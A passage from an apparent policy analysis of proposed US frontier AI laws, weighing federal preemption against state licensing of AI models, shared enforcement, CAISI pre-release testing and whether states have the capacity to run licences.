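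A state could also enforce the federal law, if Congress allowed it. In a paper on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared the draft's enforcement by state attorneys general to arrangements under the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. It argued that shared enforcement keeps the federal government from being a "single point of failure". This helps when a federal law has substantial duties and an administration neglects them. Under the Access Act, however, a state could sue only a developer that refused CAISI access, because one that allowed the tests and ignored the results would have complied in full.

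The right to receive CAISI's reports would help a state more than the right to enforce the Access Act. An attorney general who saw a bad test result could warn the state's own agencies or ask a court for an order under general law. Neither step would do what a licence does, because the developer could still release the model while the state prepared its case.

### Whether states could run a licence

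Many people who favour strict rules doubt that a state could run a licence well. Bullock, who makes the fullest version of this argument, says advanced AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that serious regulation might then be necessary. He thinks the federal government would almost certainly have to carry it out, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is the only body that can realistically be trusted with complex national security work. Agencies take years to build that ability, so he thinks Congress should start now. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

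Bullock's example of state weakness is the safety framework that xAI published under California's SB 53. He calls it barebones and says the state has no realistic way to demand more. His example shows the limits of the statute California chose to pass more than those of its staff. But licensing models would be much more demanding for a state than administering SB 53. To judge bioweapons risk, a licensing office would need biologists, computing power and probably classified information about what hostile groups are trying to do. Without these, it could approve dangerous models and delay safe ones.

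Delay would be more likely if several states required licences. Suppose ten states issued certificates, and each had an independent 90% chance of deciding on time. The chance that all ten decided on time would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A developer could release its model in the states that had decided, but it would have to keep customers in the other states from using it.

These are good reasons to have federal experts test models, and to prefer one federal licence to ten state ones, but they don't justify overriding a state licence and putting nothing in its place. In the slaughterhouse case, the federal government employed about 9,000 people to run its inspections, and they examined about 147 million animals in 2010. They could condemn an animal, and the Agriculture Secretary could in effect close a slaughterhouse that broke the rules on humane handling. California lost to a federal system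 that already made the decisions the state wanted to make. CAISI could have equally capable staff under the Access Act, but the Act would not give them any such decisions to make.

A state could also rely on federal expertise. If CAISI shared its results, the state's office would not need its own laboratory, only enough staff to read a report and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which is partly a political judgement. Classified findings are harder to share, but CAISI could give cleared state officials a summary or tell them whether a model had crossed a defined threshold. If the federal government refused to share any of this, the state would have to rely on independent evaluators and the developer's own tests. Preemption could cut off those sources too, because the FRONTIER Act's clause covers state requirements that a developer give outsiders access to its model, weights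 or test results for an evaluation.

The argument that states lack capacity also applies mainly to the certificate. A state needs only a small office to receive incident reports, and its courts already decide whether companies took reasonable care, so a shortage of biologists doesn't justify cancelling the reporting requirement or the duty of care.

On the wider debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought that the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, where the federal government is building unusual expertise, but that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now.

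According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill matches preemption to the functions that federal law takes over. The Access Act takes over one function, testing before release, so the same principle would give it a narrower preemption clause. That clause would stop states from demanding their own 30 days with each model but leave the rest of the Certification Act in force.

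Congress could then wait to see how the state licence worked and override it if it worked badly. Bullock defended this approach in a November 2025 post for LawAI, a legal research institute, arguing that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies through years of narrow, reactive preemption. But Congress may react slowly, as it did to the federal rule on mortgage lending, and a badly run state licence could hold up useful models for years.
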